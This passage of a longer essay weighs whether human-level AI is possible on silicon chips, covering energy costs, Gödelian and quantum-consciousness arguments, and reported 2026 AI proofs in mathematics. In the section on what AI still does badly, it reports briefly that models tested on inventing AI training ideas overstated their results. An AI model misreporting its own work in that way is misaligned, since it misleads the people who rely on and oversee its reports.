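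Digital computers use more energy, but any suitable machine can run an exact copy of the same model. Thousands of copies can study different data and combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton adds that backpropagation, the standard method for training digital networks, works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He therefore thinks digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

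Digital models can share knowledge much faster than people can. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights holds 560 billion bits. Human speech conveys about 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, so saying that many bits aloud would take about 450 years. A computer network can copy the whole file in seconds or minutes, although not every bit in it is useful knowledge. In a 2025 lecture whose abstract is on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said digital models are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

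Evolution's designs are weaker evidence of what works best because evolution could not copy a trained brain. A design that used extra energy to make copying possible would not have benefited an animal, but it greatly benefits an AI company that trains one model and runs a million copies.

### What Piccinini and Drayson defend

Piccinini and Neal Anderson reply to critics of medium independence by pointing to artificial neural networks. They argue that these networks carry out the same computations as parts of the brain, or similar enough ones, and can do so because neural computation doesn't depend on its material. Piccinini also counts spikes as medium independent, since what matters is when and how often they occur. Chirimuuta answers that a spike's main effect is to release chemicals at a synapse, and that what those chemicals do depends on the shapes of particular molecules.

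Chirimuuta reports a different reply from Zoe Drayson, who says that the properties of neural tissue obviously affect how a brain processes information, but the properties of silicon also affect how a laptop does. Drayson argues that computing means carrying out a formal system, so a computation in neural tissue is just as medium independent as one in electronics.

Others reject this definition. Corey Maley holds that analogue computation depends on its medium, and argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that Piccinini's theory of computation fails on either reading of "medium independence". Chirimuuta's argument is about cost, so it doesn't depend on whether the brain computes. Even if Drayson is right about the definition, a computer that thought like a person could still be too expensive to run. The networks that Piccinini and Anderson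 cite are more relevant to Chirimuuta's argument, because they have brain-like abilities and run on ordinary chips.

Cao says her doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind in everyday life. She is agnostic "or even optimistic" about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter there and researchers have already had striking successes.

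### How much a machine has to reproduce

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware, and that the only feasible route to it is synthetic biology, which she considers unrealistic at present. But she defines human-like AGI as a machine that has the full set of human capacities, "including consciousness and understanding", and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that artificial neural networks may develop, or may already have, an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence.

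Under this definition, she can be right even if AGI in the ordinary sense is built on silicon. A machine could do the full range of human cognitive work without being conscious and by methods that no brain uses. It would fail her second condition because it would lack some human capacities, but it could still do the work. Whether such a machine could be conscious is a separate dispute, and employers will probably use the machine before that dispute is resolved.

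Her argument would make a stronger case against chips if some ability needed for cognitive work depended on the chemistry. The best candidate is learning. Chirimuuta notes that the brain's ability to change its connections depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and that these networks learn at very different rates from animals. People learn many things from far fewer examples than language models need. But the cause could be a better learning method that would also work on a chip, or knowledge built in by evolution. Nobody has shown that this advantage depends on particular molecules.

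Functions that evolution combined may still be separable. A salmon swimming upstream to spawn burns some of its own muscle for fuel. This is efficient for a fish, but a boat can make the same journey with a separate engine and fuel tank. The brain's combination of cell maintenance and thinking may likewise be efficient but separable, since Chirimuuta says that evolution saved resources by starting with the molecules that cells already had.

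In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta wrote that living systems maintain their functions despite constant disturbances, so the patterns that matter may not show up in the finest details. This is consistent with her claim that the material can be crucial even when the functions are multiply realisable. But if the brain's abilities survive constant changes in its molecules, a description that omits many of those molecules is more likely to be good enough.

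### Seventeen watts against two megawatts

Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 paper in which Sharna Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 watts with about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. They describe the gap as up to six orders of magnitude, but 2 megawatts is about 118,000 times 17 watts, or about five orders of magnitude.

The comparison is misleading because a cluster, unlike a brain, can serve many people at once. In the earlier example, eight H100s run a model with 70 billion weights for 570 users at once. The chips draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, or about 10 watts per user. Doubling this to allow for cooling and other equipment gives about 20 watts, the same as a brain. At that rate, a 2-megawatt cluster could serve about 100,000 people at once and write about 30 words a second for each.

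That case is idealised because it assumes that the chips lose no time exchanging data. The most capable models are also larger and use more energy per word. Even if a leading model used 50 times as much, each user would need about a kilowatt, which costs ten cents an hour.

### Energy per task

Energy per task is a better measure than power per user because it accounts for how much work gets done. In August 2025, Google published one of the most complete measurements, which found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling but not training. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so the typical Gemini response used less energy than a person's brain would on any question that takes the person longer than that to answer. Google also said the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year.

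A median prompt is a small task, but AI agents can work for hours. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens, about 750,000 words, most of them intermediate reasoning. The energy this takes depends heavily on how many users share the chips. These figures use the same 70-billion-weight model, count only the energy the chips use, and assume they run at full power.

| Setup | Energy per token | Energy for a million tokens | Equivalent brain time at 20 watts |
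|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, one user | 15 J | 4,100 Wh | 200 hours |
| One H100, ten users | 1.7 J | 460 Wh | 23 hours |
| Eight H100s, 570 users | 0.23 J | 65 Wh | 3 hours |

If the agent's million tokens replace a day of skilled work, the best case in the table uses less energy than the worker's brain, which uses 160 watt-hours in eight hours. The worst case uses about 25 times as much as the brain, but the electricity costs only about 40 cents. The comparison also favors the human, because it counts only the brain and not the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, or the computer and heated room that most office workers need.

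Training also uses a lot of energy, but only once per model. In 2024, Meta reported that training its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At 700 watts, that is about 22 million kilowatt-hours, or what about 6,000 human brains use by age 20. Leading models now take considerably more. If a model took ten times as much energy to train and then answered 2.5 billion prompts a day for a year, roughly the number ChatGPT was receiving in mid-2025, training would add about 0.24 watt-hours to each prompt, doubling Google's figure.

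Each generation of people also has to be trained again, since every new engineer needs another 20 years of growing up and learning. Training a model with ten times the energy used for Llama would take about as much energy as 60,000 human brains use in those 20 years. If the model's copies did the work of more than 60,000 people, its training would have used less energy per worker than human brains do.

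## Whether brains have powers that no chip could have

Chirimuuta's objection is about what a machine would cost to run, so cheap enough electricity would answer it. Cheap electricity wouldn't help if the brain does something that no amount of computation can reproduce. Some critics believe this about human reasoning, and predict that machines will always fail at some things people can do. Others believe it only about conscious experience, and could accept that a machine might do everything people do.

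### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system derives theorems from a set of axioms, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For any such system S, he showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved the sentence, it could also prove that the sentence is provable, which is a contradiction. So if S is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

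The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine that produces arithmetical truths follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce S's Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the person's mind is not that machine.
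5. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas claims only that a mind beats any given machine in one respect, not that minds are better overall. That would be enough to show that minds and machines are different things.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. A person can prove only that the Gödel sentence is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that too. To do better than S, the person must know that S is consistent. That is a safe belief if S is ordinary arithmetic, but if the mind is a machine, S is the system behind all of a person's own mathematical reasoning, which nobody has inspected. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if people were machines, they would trust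 their own reasoning without being able to prove it free of contradictions, which seems to be true of people now.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that an assumption we can't do without may still be false. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for any human to work out its Gödel sentence. People also seem to have blind spots. C. H. Whiteley's example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can accept.

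The physicist Roger Penrose reworked the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. He supposes that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know by reasoning, and that she assumes she is F. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. F plus the statement "I am F" must then be sound, so she can conclude that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But the larger system captures everything she can conclude under that assumption, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

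The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is her claim to know that she is sound, and argues that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians' mistakes are another reason to doubt the claim. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that only "unassailable" truths count. His critic Drew McDermott complained that Penrose is far too vague about what makes a truth unassailable.

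Gödel himself concluded only, in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees that Gödel's incompleteness theorems alone don't show that minds are not machines. *Against Professional Philosophy* uses the Gödelian argument against AGI but accepts that it depends on strong assumptions about ideal human insight, which opponents can reject.

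The argument also has little to do with what machines can achieve in practice. It concerns a machine that never makes a mathematical mistake, and both people and neural networks make mistakes. Alan Turing said in 1947 that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent. AI systems now do research mathematics, and they would be just as useful if each had one sentence that it could never prove.

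### Why ordinary quantum effects would not be enough

Penrose concluded that human understanding depends on a physical process that no computer can imitate, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. But standard quantum mechanics is computable. A system of n two-state particles can be in a superposition, a combination of all 2ⁿ of its possible states at once, so describing it takes a list of 2ⁿ numbers. Given enough memory, an ordinary computer can calculate to any precision how those numbers change. For 50 particles, the list would fill the memory of about 225,000 H100s, and for 300 it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

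A brain that worked as a quantum computer might therefore take far too much computing power to imitate on ordinary chips, but those chips could in principle compute anything it could. Engineers could also build quantum computers to match it. Some existing quantum computers use silicon or germanium, including a small germanium one that a team in Delft demonstrated in 2021. Quantum measurements have random outcomes, but a chip can get random numbers from electrical noise, and randomness doesn't make uncomputable problems solvable.

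So Penrose needs new physics. When someone measures a superposition, only one of its states remains, and physicists disagree about how this "collapse" happens. Penrose proposes that gravity causes it. A mass in two places at once bends space-time in two ways, and he thinks that this is unstable and lasts for a time of about

t = ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. He also thinks that no algorithm can calculate which state survives. That is a further assumption, and the formula doesn't imply it.

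Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises it as identifying each non-computable collapse with a moment of conscious experience. Penrose and Hameroff first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), this requires a superposition of about 20 billion tubulins, the protein units that make up microtubules. The energy E is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a single molecule. Later versions also allow larger superpositions that collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds.

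### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition lasts only as long as nothing in its surroundings carries a record of which state the system is in. If an ion bounces off a molecule differently depending on where the molecule is, the ion carries that information away, and the molecule then behaves as if it were in one place or the other. This process, called decoherence, should happen very quickly in a warm, wet brain.

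Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition, both firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so a neuron in this state would have a million ions on both sides of its membrane at once. A collision with any one of them would reveal which side they were on and end the superposition. It would last 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, while thoughts and movements take at least a hundredth of a second.

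For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the tube's electrical polarisation that travels along the tube and is in two places at once. The electric force from a nearby ion destroys the superposition in a time of about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. N is the number of elementary charges in the kink, about a thousand. q is the electron's charge, g is Coulomb's constant, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. If a and s are both about the tube's width, the time is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Tegmark left out collisions with water and the effect of about a thousand other nearby ions. Including them would make the time even shorter.

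Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, reply that Orch OR involves no such kink. In their theory each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes, and the positions of each atomic nucleus in the two shapes need to be only about one nuclear width apart, which makes s about ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed. They also treat tubulin as an electric dipole, with separated positive and negative charge, and calculate that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggest that ordered water and a gel around the tubes could extend this to a tenth of a second. They agree with Tegmark about superpositions involving firing neurons, but say that Orch OR doesn't need them.

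| Source | Superposition of | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | a kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes, with ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Orch OR, original requirement | 20 billion tubulins | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Orch OR, later requirement | about 10¹⁵ tubulins | 10⁻⁷ |

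None of the microtubule figures is reliable. Hagan and colleagues point out that Tegmark's formula gives longer times at higher temperatures, although heat should shorten them. But they use a modified version of the same formula and acknowledge that their longer times break one of its assumptions. A 2004 recalculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gave 10⁻⁹ seconds when it treated the microtubule as a charge and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds when it treated it as a dipole. Tegmark's conclusion about neurons is much more reliable, and it means any quantum computation in microtubules would have to pass its results to cells that behave classically.

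### What experiments have found

Experiments have found some quantum optical effects in microtubules. Microtubules contain tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to another tryptophan. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that this energy travelled 6.6 nanometres in a solution of microtubules, and 5.6 or 5.8 nanometres when researchers added one of two anaesthetics. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* that more than 100,000 tryptophans could emit light collectively, and their fluorescence measurements fit this prediction.

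These results are interesting but fall far short of what Orch OR requires. A tubulin unit is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy in the first experiment travelled less than the length of one unit. The theory needs billions of units in a single superposition. The experiments also used ultraviolet light on microtubules outside the brain.

The most widely cited animal evidence is *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and timed how long an anaesthetic gas took to make them unconscious. The gas took 69 seconds longer on average than it had before the drug. The researchers doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

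But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can build up tolerance to the gas. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the 69-second delay. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of their sessions, though over roughly ten weeks. Even if the drug caused the whole delay, this would show only that microtubules affect anaesthesia. They could do so through their role in carrying materials inside neurons, and the experiment did not measure any quantum effects.

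In another series of experiments, Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez found an unusual MRI signal in conscious people and interpreted it as quantum entanglement in the brain. *Conscious active inference II*, which is sympathetic to Orch OR, acknowledges that a critic has challenged this interpretation, though without offering another explanation of the signal.

Physicists have also looked for gravity-related collapse itself. Lajos Diósi independently proposed the same collapse time as Penrose and added a detailed account of how collapse happens, in which it constantly jostles charged particles and makes them give off faint radiation. A team searched for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and in 2021 ruled out the simplest combination of Diósi's dynamics with Penrose's ideas. The XENONnT dark-matter detector has since tightened the limit about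 eightfold. But Penrose's own proposal doesn't predict radiation, so *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) concludes that his collapse time remains untested.

Supporters read the evidence much more favourably. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) makes perhaps the strongest case, though Wiest also worked on the rat study. But *What is quantum biology?* (Scholes and Fleming, 2026) says that the role of microtubules in consciousness still "awaits experimental verification". *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) calls for direct measurements of decoherence times in microtubules, which would be far more informative than more estimates.

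Even a superposition that lasted a full second wouldn't establish that its collapse is non-computable, which is the claim in the theory that matters for AGI. The only real argument for that claim is from Gödel's theorem. Penrose still holds this view, as he explains in a talk on FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*. If he is right, today's chips lack something important, but engineers might be able to build devices that use the same physics.

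*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* raises a different problem, which is that an agent has to copy its model of the world to try out possible actions, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow exact copies of an unknown quantum state. Defenders of Orch OR could reply that agency is classical and only consciousness is quantum. But then the theory would give no reason to think that a chip can't plan and act as well as a person.

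### Is the brain too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible without appealing to new physics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
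2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no such model of a complex system is possible.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, roughly, one whose behaviour depends on its whole history and doesn't settle into stable averages. Statistical models that learn from past data therefore can't reliably predict what such a system will do next. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

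Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith prove much less than they claim. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. They show at most that existing mathematics can't model the brain perfectly, and they rely on the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics could. Rapaport adds that the complex-systems specialists they cite describe those systems as "algorithmic".

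He also asks why a model would have to be perfect. People get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world, and a self-driving car only has to be as safe as a human driver. This seems the better objection, because it applies even if perfect models are impossible. A weather simulation can produce realistic weather even though it can't predict the rain in a particular street a month ahead. Similarly, a machine could think as well as a person without predicting what any particular person will think next.

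According to Against Professional Philosophy, a later edition of the book relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step. But Wolfram's best-known examples are simple computer programs, so irreducibility doesn't by itself prevent a computer from carrying out a process.

Step 1 is the weakest, because engineers often build things that they can't fully analyse. Today's AI systems, for example, don't emulate brains, and even their developers can't predict in detail what they will do. Landgrebe and Smith also considered it impossible to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models still make mistakes, but they now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so that prediction looks poor. The prediction is important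 to their argument because they regard mastery of language as sufficient for AGI.

### Intelligence without experience

Other critics allow that a chip could behave as intelligently as a person, and deny only that it would understand or feel anything.

| Critic | What a conventional computer lacks | Could it behave intelligently? | Could another kind of machine be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Searle | the brain's causal powers | Yes | Yes, if it had equivalent powers |
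| Christof Koch | an integrated physical structure | Yes | Yes, with different wiring |
| Anil Seth | the properties of a living thing | Yes | Perhaps, if it were sufficiently lifelike |
| Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru | computation inseparable from its material | Yes | Perhaps, on new hardware |

In his Chinese room argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a person in a room who knows no Chinese and follows a rule book to answer Chinese messages. The answers are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program, because it too only handles symbols by rules. He thinks the brain produces understanding through its biology, much as the stomach produces digestion.

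The usual reply is that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand. Whoever is right, Searle assumed that the room answers every message correctly, so his argument can't show that a machine would fail at any particular task. The argument also doesn't rule out silicon, because Searle accepted that a machine made of different material from the brain might understand if it had the same causal powers. He never said precisely what those powers are.

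Koch's view rests on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's present state determines its past and future states beyond what its parts would do separately. To calculate Φ, one finds the division of the system that makes the least difference. If that division makes no difference, as in any network where signals flow only one way, Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system as a whole isn't conscious.

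Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the physical hardware, whatever program it runs. Each transistor in a conventional processor directly affects only a few others, so supporters of the theory expect the chip to break up into tiny units with almost no integrated information (Φ). Koch says that even a simulation of the brain's complete biology would therefore not be conscious on such a chip. Futurism's *Neuroscientist* presents this as a reason why researchers will never reach AGI on conventional computers, but Koch's quoted words are only about consciousness. His objection is to the design of conventional chips rather than to silicon, since a neuromorphic chip with enough feedback in its physical wiring might be conscious.

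The theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests on 256 people. The theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the team didn't find this sustained synchronisation. The results also counted against a rival theory. Koch's views may have changed since the Futurism article. *Follow the Evidence* (Hartmann, 2026) describes him expressing new doubts at a symposium in Porto.

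Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a newer version of Searle's biological naturalism. He argues that the brain's basic job is to keep the body alive by constantly predicting and regulating its internal state. On his account, emotions and the sense of self grow out of this regulation, which depends on metabolism down to single cells. He thinks consciousness in current kinds of AI is unlikely, and warns that people tend to assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans. The evidence is limited, because every creature we know to be conscious is both alive and made largely of carbon and water, and this alone can't tell us which of these properties matters.

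Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain computes, but not in the way digital computers do. Spikes are discrete events, while voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, and the discrete and continuous processes affect each other. Processes at the scale of molecules, cells and whole networks also depend on one another, so nobody can separate the brain's software from its hardware. They suggest that consciousness may require this style of computation. If so, analogue or neuromorphic chips might come closer to consciousness than GPUs, though nobody has shown that any of these features produces it.

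Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) say in *Consciousness science* that the biophysical basis of consciousness remains a substantial challenge for science. That uncertainty matters for how people should treat AI systems, but it is no reason to doubt their capabilities.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The thought experiment assumes that surgeons replace all of a person's neurons with chips, and that each chip responds exactly as its neuron did. This sets aside the difficulty Cao raised, of matching a neuron's chemical signals. Under these assumptions, the person still talks, works and solves problems as before, so the silicon brain is as intelligent as the original.

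The effect on the person's experience is much less clear. Chalmers argued in 1995 that it would stay the same. It would be very odd if a single neuron made the difference between full consciousness and none. It would also be odd if experience faded gradually. Halfway through, the person might see only a dull pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, so they would be completely wrong about their own experience despite reasoning perfectly well.

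Chalmers also imagined a switch between a part of the brain and a silicon copy of it. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch would change the colours the person saw. But the person would never notice, because what they thought and said would stay the same. He found this so implausible that he concluded the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material.

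Searle thought that experience might well fade as chips replaced the brain. He imagined a patient who is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice describing a red object. A supporter of integrated information theory can also accept that the experience disappears, because on this theory consciousness depends on the physical structure that produces the brain's signals. The chips produce the same signals, so the patient's reports stay the same. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But those patients' brains no longer work normally, and the replaced brain does, so the comparison only partly answers Chalmers.

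Another response is that the surgery is impossible. Penrose would say that no computable chip could respond to every input as a neuron does, and Landgrebe and Smith would say that nobody could model a neuron well enough to build one. If they are right, the patient's thinking should get worse as the operation goes on. Seth doubts that a perfect replacement could exist, for much the same reason as Cao. This doubt is a good objection to Chalmers's argument about consciousness, which needs an exact copy, but it is a much weaker objection to AGI because AGI doesn't require one.

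Surgeons already replace small parts of the nervous system with electronics, and people with cochlear implants report that they hear. This would not surprise any of these critics, because the implant only sends signals to a living brain. They would find it harder to explain a similar report from someone with an artificial auditory cortex, though Searle and Koch could still say that the report was only behaviour.

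## What machines on silicon chips have done, and how far beyond humans they could go

The leading AI systems all run on digital CMOS chips, mostly NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's and Amazon's own processors, so their performance is a test of whether silicon can support general intelligence. If silicon can't, machines made from it should keep failing at some kinds of thinking.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

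The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

OpenAI ran many agents on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups looked for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems onto Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after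 the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, each produced an average of about 41 tokens a second, close to the 48 that a single H100 can give one user of a 70-billion-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the run cost "millions of dollars". OpenAI hasn't published the run's energy use, but at 50 times the best-case figure of 0.23 joules per token, it would have been about 415,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as 120 human brains use by age 20.

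People chose the problem and steered the agents' search. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the credit is disputed. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on the account least favourable to the agents, they had to turn an idea into a complete proof.

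The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to it, all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company's model Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did improve a related result, raising the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

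Three months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement. Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false one.

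Alpöge did much of the early thinking. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and Claude had estimated a 0.05% chance of one within a 40-day window.

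Some results need less guidance. Torres cites a comparison with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Benchmark scores have risen just as fast. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. AI developers didn't switch to a new kind of transistor in those 14 months, so the gain must have come from better training and software, and from more and faster chips of the existing kind.

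The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). He seems right about solving well-defined problems, but it is less clear that AI has overtaken humans in deciding which problems are worth solving, which people did in both of these cases.

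### What AI still does badly

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the proofs that pass. An idea for training AI models is harder to check, because testing it means training a model.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI can invent such ideas. Human researchers had recently found a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen this technique to find something equally good, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their results.

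In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of their papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways.

Neither test gives evidence that the chips held the models back. People invented the self-teaching technique with the same kinds of GPU that the models had for their experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, states that compute is not the bottleneck. The models may lack judgement because they are too small, and better chips might allow bigger ones, but that would be an argument for more hardware rather than a different material.

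At least one poor result was largely a software problem. ARC is a series of tests in which the solver has to work out unstated rules. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official program for running one of these tests deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the old actions, the same model on the same chips scored 38.3% instead of 13.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. The new score is still low, and the software fix doesn't explain the remaining shortfall.

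Long-term memory is more closely tied to hardware. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from a job as an employee does. If the weights changed separately for each user, users could no longer share one copy, and the savings from serving many people at once would disappear. But a model can store new learning in a small add-on. Edward Hu and colleagues showed in *LoRA* (2021) that a 35-megabyte add-on could adapt GPT-3 to a new task without a new 350-gigabyte copy of the model. An H100 with 10 gigabytes of free memory could hold nearly 300 add-ons of that size. It is harder to get a model to keep learning for years without forgetting what it knew, and that seems to be a problem of training methods.

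Physical work is probably where machines lag furthest behind people. Figure, a Californian robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory. The work was useful, but it was one task repeated many times. The robots' forearms, which have motors and cables packed into a small space, failed more often than any other component.

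Chips hold robots back more than data centres, because a robot has to carry its computer or put up with the delay of a radio link. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots from 2025, uses up to 130 watts and reads its memory at 273 gigabytes per second. If a robot has to run its whole model ten times a second, the weights can take up at most 27 gigabytes. This rules out the largest models but leaves room for bigger ones than the 7-billion-weight model that Figure described in early 2025, which ran seven to nine times a second. Faster memory would help, but it wouldn't fix problems with a robot's forearm or supply the data about the physical world that Dettmers considers too expensive to collect.

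### Whether AGI already exists

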